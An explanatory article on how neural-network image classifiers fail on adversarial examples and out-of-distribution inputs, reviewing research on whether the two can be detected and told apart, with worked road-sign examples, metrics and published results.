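# Telling Adversarial Examples Apart from Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Neural Networks

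## What are adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs, and why tell them apart?

Neural-network classifiers tend to fail on both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network mislabels it. An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data and usually shows something the network never learned to recognise. Both can produce a confident wrong answer. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, but some have examined whether one system can detect both kinds of input and tell them apart.

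Both problems stem from the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. In practice, a camera can capture things from outside that distribution.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

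Take a camera in a car, connected to a network that sorts pictures of road signs into just three classes: stop, speed limit and yield. The layers of the network turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, which summarise the picture. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit, written z. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

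p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If a network gives a picture logits of 5 for stop, 2 for speed limit and 1 for yield, softmax converts them to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the network classifies the picture as "stop". The largest value, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability, which people commonly use as a measure of confidence.

The classifier's probabilities for its three classes always add up to 1, with no option for "none of these". A picture of a cow, which belongs to none of the classes, therefore also gets three probabilities, and the largest can still be high.

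### Adversarial examples

Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both problems, give the standard definition. Write f(x) for the label that the network assigns to an input x. An adversarial example is then

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the size of the change. Most experiments use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change.

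An attacker who knows the network's weights finds δ by computing the gradient of the loss (the measure of error used in training) with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most widely used attack, starts from a random point inside the budget, changes the pixels this way in many small steps, and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

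The formula relies on two assumptions: the network classified the original input correctly, and a change this small doesn't change the true label, so an attacked stop sign is still a stop sign. The second assumption matters more here.

Road signs are popular targets, partly because they are easy to reach. A 2025 review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, describes an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations, which uses printed black and white stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for one plain sticker that causes errors on many different signs when placed in the same position. Such attacks fit the formula only loosely. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that a physical perturbation usually has to be much larger than a digital one because it must survive being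 photographed. A black sticker on red paint exceeds any small L∞ budget even if it covers little of the sign, though a human driver would still have no doubt about what the sign means.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

"A different distribution" can mean several things. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Under a covariate shift, the inputs change but the set of labels stays the same, as when the stop sign has snow on it or the camera is new. Under a semantic shift, the labels change too, because inputs of new classes arrive, such as a tram-crossing sign that belongs to none of the network's three classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a picture can show either or both.

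How a classifier should respond depends on the type of shift. Engineers normally want it to keep working under covariate shift, so that it still recognizes snowy stop signs. Yang and colleagues argue that it should make no prediction under semantic shift, because an OOD input by definition has a label outside the training set. OOD detection usually means detecting semantic shift, though they allow exceptions. For example, a hospital may prefer a model that makes no prediction on any medical image unlike its training data, even when the disease is one it was trained to recognize.

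Detectors do not separate new classes from covariate shift very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely heavily on covariate shift, though they are meant to find new classes, and so easily mistake known classes in an unfamiliar style for OOD inputs. A simple model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate shift almost perfectly. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark by responding to a dataset's visual style, and then flag known classes as OOD whenever it snows. For this reason, the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) has a setting in which covariate-shifted images of known classes count as in-distribution.

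Researchers also divide OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the known classes. For the three-class network, a "no entry" sign would be near OOD and the cow would be far OOD. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect. ImageNet-1K is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For networks trained on it, the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists NINCO and SSB-hard among the near-OOD datasets, and surface textures, handwritten digits and house numbers among the far-OOD ones.

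Chiang and Lee (2022) use the term OOD loosely in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, counting any second dataset as OOD. One of their pairs consists of long and short film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. They acknowledge that one could just as well call the two in-distribution with each other. A classifier trained on the long reviews can still give the short ones a valid label, so the argument for refusing to answer does not apply to that pair.

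### The four cells

Karunanayake and colleagues place all of these inputs on one plane. Covariate shift runs along the horizontal axis. Adversarial examples lie closest to the training data, because the change is so small, and style changes and shifts of domain lie further out. Semantic shift runs up the vertical axis, from near OOD to far OOD. Where the two meet they put adversarial OOD inputs, which belong to no known class and also carry a crafted perturbation. (Whether an adversarial example is itself a kind of OOD input is a matter of dispute, and the answer depends on what one means by "distribution".)

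Cutting each axis in two, into clean or attacked and known or unknown class, gives four cells.

| Input | On the road | Correct label | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean in-distribution | An ordinary stop sign | Stop | Classify it |
| Adversarial in-distribution | A stop sign with a crafted sticker | Still stop | Recover the label, report an attack |
| Clean OOD | A tram-crossing sign | None on the list | Abstain, ask the driver, keep the picture |
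| Adversarial OOD | A poster altered so that the network labels it "stop" | None on the list | Abstain, report an attack |

Real accidents do not always fit one category. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. Karunanayake and colleagues call this a natural adversarial example. But nobody had altered the trailer to fool the system, so the crash does not meet their own formal definition of an adversarial example, and defenses against an attacker would not have helped.

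### Three different tasks

Joint detection flags both adversarial examples and OOD inputs without distinguishing between them. Separation assigns each input to one of three groups: in-distribution, adversarial or OOD. Robust OOD detection concerns whether an OOD detector still gives the right answer when someone has altered the input to mislead the detector itself.

An OOD detector is a function g with g(x) = 1 if x is in-distribution and g(x) = 0 if it is not. A robust detector must give the same answer for x + δ as for x, for every δ within the budget. The attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the gradient of the classification loss, and can push in either direction. The attack can make the poster pass for a real sign, or make a real stop sign look out-of-distribution so that the car ignores it. In robust OOD detection, "adversarial in-distribution input" therefore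 has a second meaning, an in-distribution input altered to make the detector reject it, whatever label the classifier gives it. Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for methods that handle both attacks on the classifier and clean OOD inputs. The term covers joint detection, and also networks that classify attacked inputs correctly while rejecting unknown ones.

Robust OOD detection and joint detection can require opposite responses to the same input. If an image of a stop sign has a small crafted perturbation, a robust OOD detector should accept it because it still shows a known class, but a joint detector should flag it. One threshold on one score cannot do both, and success at one task does not imply progress on the other.

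Chiang and Lee describe the same ambiguity from the user's side. A detector with two outputs might separate in-distribution inputs from everything else, which would group adversarial examples with OOD inputs. It might instead separate OOD inputs from everything else, which would group adversarial examples with normal inputs. The designer of an OOD detector often does not specify which, because the tests never include adversarial examples.

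### Why the response should differ

The main reason for separation is that an adversarial example has a right answer and an OOD input (in the semantic sense) does not.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use road signs to explain why a self-driving car needs to recover the original label of a tampered sign. If the car detects tampering with a stop sign and discards the image, it drives through the junction. If it brakes whenever it detects tampering, it stops in the middle of the road when the tampered sign was a speed limit.

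The method recovers the original label by attacking the picture again. It repeatedly makes small changes that lower the network's confidence in its current label, until the label flips. This tends to work because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, the surface where the network's top class changes, so a small change is enough to cross back. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one iterative attack moved the pictures by 0.27 on average in the L2 norm, and a re-attack of about 0.0008 was enough to restore the label. Across seven attacks and three image datasets, the method recovered the original label for at least 91% of untargeted adversarial examples, meaning those where the attacker accepts any wrong label. It did worse when the attacker aimed at a particular class. When the target was the class the network ranked fifth, recovery on CIFAR-10 was still about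 85% for the iterative attack, but only 12% for a one-step attack that moved the pictures much further from the boundary.

The method assumes that every input it receives is adversarial, and this limitation is the best argument for telling the two kinds of anomaly apart. It will alter a clean stop sign so that the network mislabels it, and it will replace the tram-crossing sign's meaningless label with another meaningless one. The method is therefore only as useful as the detector that selects its inputs, and a detector that doesn't separate adversarial from out-of-distribution inputs will send it images that have no correct label to recover.

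Different responses make sense for an OOD input. The car can hand control to the driver, as in Yang and colleagues' example. The developers can also keep the picture for later training, as in the related field of novelty detection, where unfamiliar inputs are treated as training material and not as errors. The best response depends on the kind of shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mentions denoising, discarding and retraining as alternatives. Retraining on attacked pictures in the belief that they show a new class of sign would be a mistake that an attacker might welcome.

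The other reason is that the two kinds of input are evidence of different situations. A tram-crossing sign means that the car is in a town with trams, while a crafted sticker means that somebody is trying to cause a crash and may try again elsewhere. This argument is weaker outside road signs. In malware or fraud detection, both of which Karunanayake and colleagues discuss, a genuinely new input may also come from a criminal.

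The same survey argues that a single mechanism for both threats is simpler to build, needs fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two, which is a reason not to separate them. If the system has only one fallback, such as a human reviewer who looks at every flagged item, joint detection is mostly enough, and separation adds little beyond a better log. Separation is worth the added complexity when the system has to act on its own and has different actions available for the two threats, as in the car example.

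### Scores, thresholds and how to read the metrics

Almost all detectors work in the same way. They compute a number for each input, the score, and raise an alarm if it falls on the wrong side of a set value, the threshold. Suppose the score is the maximum softmax probability, higher meaning more normal, and that a test uses six ordinary signs and four OOD pictures:

- ordinary: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.60
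- OOD: 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40

With a threshold of 0.80, the detector accepts five of the six ordinary signs and wrongly accepts one OOD picture, which scored 0.93. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. *OpenOOD* (2022) interprets it as the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six ordinary signs and four OOD pictures here form 24 pairs. The OOD picture at 0.93 scores lower than three of the signs, the one at 0.70 scores lower than five, and the other two score lower than all six. That puts 20 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of about 0.83.

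FPR95 does fix a threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and measures the share of anomalous inputs accepted at that threshold. Lower is better. With only six ordinary signs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60. The detector then also accepts two of the four OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 50%. This metric depends heavily on the worst-scoring ordinary inputs. If the sign at 0.60 had scored 0.85 instead, FPR95 would have halved to 25%, while AUROC would only have risen from 0.83 to 0.88.

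Neither number reflects how rare anomalies are. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs rejects the other 5%, so a car that passes 200 ordinary signs in an hour would raise ten false alarms, and it may well not meet a real anomaly in that time. Papers also differ on which class they call positive. *OpenOOD* uses in-distribution inputs, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses OOD inputs, so "false positive" can mean different things in two papers being compared.

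An AUROC can also fall below 0.5, and with adversarial examples it often does. If the four OOD pictures above are replaced with four attacked signs that score 0.999, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, only 6 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.25. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured the AUROC on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the maximum softmax probability to detect two sets of OOD pictures and then pictures attacked with PGD at three budgets.

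| Anomalous inputs | AUROC of maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.890 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.853 |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 0.370 |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 0.105 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 0.023 |

The OOD pictures mostly have lower confidence than ordinary ones. The attacked pictures have higher confidence, because PGD keeps raising the probability of the wrong class for as long as the budget allows. Karunanayake and colleagues note that an attack that stops as soon as the label changes often leaves the confidence lower than it was, and that the attacker can avoid this by continuing. Treating high confidence as suspicious instead would raise the AUROC to 0.977 for the strongest attack in the table, but lower it to 0.11 for house numbers.

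## Are adversarial examples themselves out-of-distribution?

Adversarial examples are not out-of-distribution (OOD) in the semantic sense, because they still belong to one of the network's classes. Many researchers call them OOD anyway because they think the perturbation moves an image outside the region where natural images lie. If so, a good enough detector of unfamiliar inputs should also catch attacks. Otherwise, an adversarial example can be as typical as any other image, except that the network misclassifies it.

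### How a small change can have a large effect

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) summarises one early explanation, that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A linear model adds up thousands of small terms, so an attacker can change the total a lot by nudging them all in the same direction.

Take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the changes push the logit in the same direction:

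3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the logit typically moves by only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The adversarial perturbation and the noise are the same size in both the L∞ and L2 norms, but the adversarial perturbation moves the logit 55 times as far. A detector that measured only the size of the perturbation could not tell them apart.

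In this example the attacker's perturbation is an exact multiple of the list of weights, so it moves the picture in a single direction, and the picture's position along that direction is its logit. If the logits of ordinary pictures routinely differ by more than 0.96, the attacked picture is well within the normal range. If they hardly differ, the attacked picture is an obvious outlier. Whether adversarial examples are OOD therefore depends on how much ordinary pictures vary in the directions that attackers use.

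### The off-manifold hypothesis

Natural pictures take up very little of the space of possible pictures. Choosing a picture's 3,072 values at random almost always gives static. Researchers usually assume that natural pictures lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples lie close to this surface but not on it. The training pictures are all on the manifold, so training does little to control how the network behaves just off it.

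Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold, using pictures whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For any attacked letter, they could then search for the closest picture that the same process could have made from that letter and typeface. They ran PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, roughly ten times 8/255, and collected 4,377 adversarial examples. The closest legitimate picture was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the length of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the picture almost at right angles to the manifold. They got the same result with 3,837 adversarial examples made from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate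 the manifold using the flat surface through each picture and its 50 nearest neighbours.

This is good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but random noise leaves it too. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the manifold has 50 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average 50/784, or 6%, of its squared length along it. About 97% of the perturbation's length would then count as distance from the manifold. A detector that measured this distance would respond to camera noise as well as to attacks.

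Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation for why attacks move off the image manifold. In their model, the decision boundary first settles very close to the manifold during training. It then forms shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the training pictures of one class and just above those of the other. The shortest way across the boundary is then straight off the manifold rather than towards pictures of the other class. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and look like noise.

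They tested the model on MNIST (small grey pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from that code. They split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and measured how much of the change in the logits came from the first part. They also ran attacks that could only move along the manifold, and compared how far these had to go with how far an unrestricted attack had to go.

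For comparison, suppose a network is equally sensitive in all n input directions, k of which lie along the manifold. The on-manifold part of an adversarial perturbation should then produce k/n of its effect, and an attack restricted to the manifold should have to go √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one to have the same effect.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect from the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
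| Share expected with equal sensitivity | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Distance expected with equal sensitivity | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |

The on-manifold part of the perturbation has very little effect, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet its effect is about what its share of the directions would suggest, and on MNIST it is four times more. Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison with random vectors and found that attacks pointed further off the manifold than chance only on CIFAR-10. Attacks may leave the manifold mainly because far more directions lead off it than along it, which would be true even without dimples.

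The estimated manifold is also very rough. The CIFAR-10 images were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from their reconstructions, while an attack that was free to leave the manifold needed to move an image by only about 0.3. Even if adversarial examples leave the true manifold, a detector built on an estimate this rough would have difficulty detecting this.

More recent evidence comes from CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks push CLIP's picture embeddings into directions that clean embeddings rarely use. However, such patterns are sometimes artifacts of the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) traced a similar difference on MNIST to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in clean digits but usually become slightly positive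 under attack. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such blank border.

### Errors on the manifold

If adversarial examples existed only because attacks leave the data manifold, an attack that stayed on it should fail. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, usually cited as "Adversarial Spheres", on data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to decide which sphere the point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran a modified PGD attack that moved the point back onto its sphere after every step.

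The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so each error is exactly as probable as the point the attack started from.

The same paper contains a proof that any imperfect classifier has this problem. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

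Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million only raises it to about 0.23. The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, wherever one chooses to put the poles. The errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface has to stretch nearly to the equator.

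It is unclear how far this carries over to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies an average of 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore does not force errors to be that close, so a better network could in principle keep them further away.

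Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, looked for on-manifold errors in real pictures. They used a generative model, which produces a picture from a short code, and attacked the code instead of the pixels. They tested networks with standard training and networks with adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures with their correct labels. The table shows how often the networks were still right.

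| Network | PGD on the pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones against both standard and adversarially trained networks. For standard networks, their figures support this only on CIFAR-10. For adversarially trained networks, the gap is large on all three datasets, but the comparison is not quite fair because the on-manifold attack, which changes the code, has no limit on how much the pixels change.

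A second experiment on CIFAR-10 did restrict the directions an attack could use. The standard network's accuracy was 12% when attacks could use only the 500 directions in which clean pictures vary most, and 22% when they could use only the 500 in which clean pictures vary least. Attacks can apparently succeed with either set. This does not contradict the finding that on-manifold attacks have to go several times as far. Shamir and colleagues allowed only 128 directions on CIFAR-10, and they measured the distance an attack needed, not its success rate under a fixed limit on the size of the change.

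The best-controlled evidence on images comes from the Squiggles data of Kindermans and Staats. Each image shows a curve, and the network classifies whether the curve crosses itself. A formula generates the curve from a list of numbers, so changing the numbers moves the image along the manifold, and a program can recompute the true label after every move. Recomputing the label matters because an on-manifold attack can change it, for example by pulling a loop open.

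A network trained on 66 million of these pictures reached an accuracy of 98.75%. A pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15, too small to spot easily, cut this to 12.86%. The most effective on-manifold attack only cut it to 94.8%, and the mistakes it caused were mostly on curves that people would also find hard. Doubling the resolution, which adds many more directions off the manifold, made the network more vulnerable to pixel attacks and less vulnerable to on-manifold ones.

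Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training pictures, in effect thickening the manifold to include small perturbations. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They see this as support for the off-manifold hypothesis, and the result is hard to interpret any other way for these data. However, they note that the same defence works much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

 

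In the noise experiment, once the training data include noise, a PGD perturbation and a random one of the same length are equally probable. A detector that relied on probability alone could not tell them apart, even though PGD still causes far more errors.

These experiments suggest that ordinary attacks leave the manifold because errors are easier to find off it, and that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that on-manifold adversarial examples of their letters existed but were much harder to find, and that they became rarer as more training data reduced the network's normal error rate.

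### A set of inputs or a single input

A distribution describes a process that produces many inputs, so "out-of-distribution" is an awkward term for a single picture, as Kindermans and Staats point out. Recognising a particular input as adversarial is harder than determining whether a set of adversarial examples differs statistically from a set of clean inputs.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This doesn't show that each adversarial example is out-of-distribution. The clean test images that a network gets wrong also have a different distribution from the whole test set, because they were selected for being wrong, but each is still an ordinary test image.

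The comparison used a two-sample test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between two sets of inputs. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the sets probably come from different distributions. A batch of 50 adversarial examples was usually enough for the test to reject, in all 200 repetitions, the hypothesis that they came from the clean distribution. The number ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the attack and the data. However, the test missed an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per MNIST digit, even with 500 examples.

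The test also responds to harmless changes. Mirrored digits had an MMD of 0.306, compared with 0.14 for digits altered by the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes about 20 pixels, and 0.105 for clean digits.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a stronger attack, and on CIFAR-10 it detected no difference between adversarial and ordinary images, even with 10,000 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the test had failed because of how people had used it. They measured the similarity of inputs with a deep network instead of a simple formula, tuned the test for sensitivity, and accounted for the possibility that adversarial examples are not independent of each other. With these changes, the test distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones.

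Sets of adversarial and clean inputs do differ, but a test that compares sets is little help when a car has to classify a single sign. The test is also less likely to detect adversarial examples if an attacker mixes a few of them into many clean inputs.

To detect single adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class to the classifier and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. On MNIST, this caught over 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes all the pixels in one step, and about 84% of those from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). But when they trained the outlier class on FGSM alone, it caught fewer than 10% of the JSMA examples. When they trained it on JSMA instead, it caught at least 77% of the FGSM examples. The outlier class seems to learn traces of particular attacks more than features that all adversarial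 examples share.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that this kind of detector caught 70% of attacks only when it also flagged 40% of clean pictures. They also tested a detector that estimates how likely a picture's features are, given the training pictures of the same class. For 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, it rated the adversarial version as more likely than the original.

### "Crafted" describes an input's origin

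Single inputs are difficult for a more basic reason. A picture is "crafted" if somebody changed it to cause an error, so the label depends on the picture's history. Two pictures with different histories can be identical in every pixel.

Suppose a point drawn at random from one of the spheres is misclassified, and an attacker then reaches the same point with PGD. A detector that receives only the point cannot distinguish the unlucky test input from the adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their spheres, because most errors are a small step away from some correctly classified point and so no feature would reveal tampering. The white trailer in the Florida crash was a natural input that had the effect of an attack.

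This argument rules out certainty, but detection can still work in practice. Attack algorithms often leave traces that natural processes almost never produce, such as the faint grey borders on MNIST digits, and a detector can reasonably treat these as strong evidence of an attack. But the attacker can often avoid leaving them, in this case by not changing the border pixels. Crafted inputs also don't have to stay close to the original. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make large changes to inputs without changing the network's answer.

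### Which definitions make the answer yes

Adversarial examples are not out-of-distribution if the term means belonging to an unknown class. If it means lying outside the region where the data can occur, at least some adversarial examples are not out-of-distribution either, because the errors on the spheres and the on-manifold errors in the Squiggles data are inside that region.

Whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution depends on the definition. As a group, they have a different distribution from clean data. If the term means lying off the data manifold, they usually qualify because ordinary pixel attacks move inputs off it, though random noise does too. If the term covers any input that comes from a different process than the training data, they always qualify, but the pixels alone may not be enough to tell whether a given input is out-of-distribution.

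## Which methods detect each kind on its own?

Most detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs look for signs that an input resembles none of the known classes, such as low confidence or unusual features. Detectors of adversarial examples usually look for side effects of the perturbation. They cannot rely on low confidence, because an attack can raise the network's confidence.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

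*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that many common classifiers eventually become more confident as their inputs move further from the training data. The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

For any input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the logits are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix of weights and a is a list of constants. The on/off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a.

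Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows.

Suppose that in this last region the logits of the road-sign classifier are 2α + 1 for stop, 1.5α + 3 for speed limit and −α for yield. At α = 10 they are 21, 18 and −10, and the confidence in "stop" is 95.3%. At α = 20 they are 41, 33 and −20, and the confidence is 99.97%. The gap between the top two logits keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100%. This happens unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, which they hardly ever do in a trained network.

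Rescaling the logits does not solve the problem. Dividing them all by 1,000 before softmax only raises the α at which the network in this example reaches 99.97%, from 20 to about 16,000.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore experimented with images of random noise, scaling them up until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they then clipped the values back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. After scaling by 8.1, clipping sets nearly 90% of the values to the maximum, so the images are odd, but a camera could in principle produce them.

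Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, do not have this flaw. Their logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from each training example. When an input is far from all the training data, every logit is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

### Four scores for out-of-distribution inputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. Many methods add a temperature T, which divides the logits:

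p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), S(x) = max_k p_k(x; T)

With T = 1, this is the usual confidence. A higher T makes the probabilities more equal, and can also change which of two pictures gets the higher score. When T is very large, the score is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

where z̄ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit is above the average, while at T = 1 it depends mostly on the closest competitors.

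ODIN, a method from 2018, combines a temperature with a small change to the picture. If ŷ is the label the network has chosen, ODIN computes

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

and uses the maximum softmax probability of x̃ as the score. The step is like an adversarial attack in reverse, because it changes every pixel slightly to make the network more confident in its current label. The idea is that ordinary pictures gain more confidence from this than OOD ones do. But as Hein and colleagues point out, a step towards higher confidence cannot expose inputs that already have a confidence near 100%.

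The energy score uses the logits without turning them into probabilities:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.936, and so do logits of 1, −2 and −3. Their energy scores are 5.07 and 1.07, so an energy-based detector can tell them apart. This helps to detect unfamiliar inputs if familiar ones tend to produce larger logits. However, the energy score does not avoid the problem described by the ReLU theorem, because it is never lower than the top logit and so grows without limit wherever the top logit does.

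(Strictly speaking, the energy is the negative of this number. Papers flip the sign so that a higher score means a more normal input.)

Nearest-neighbour scores compare features. The detector stores the features h of the training pictures and measures how far a new picture's features are from the k-th closest of them:

S(x) = −‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖₂

Typical values of k on ImageNet range from 50 to 1,000. This score can avoid the ReLU problem because features that grow without limit also move away from those of every stored picture. But the best-known version scales all features to the same length, which removes that protection.

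It is hard to say which score is best. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared several on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) did the same for larger networks trained on ImageNet, including Swin-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network). Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC and then the average FPR95, over six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

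| Score | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90, 37% | 0.82, 61% | 0.74, 78% |
| ODIN | 0.86, 64% | 0.46, 86% | 0.59, 78% |
| Energy | 0.90, 48% | 0.62, 78% | 0.87, 50% |

Energy detects OOD inputs much better than the maximum softmax probability on ConvNeXt-B but much worse on Swin-B, where ODIN does worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, energy and the maximum softmax probability have almost the same AUROC, but energy accepts more OOD pictures at the FPR95 threshold.

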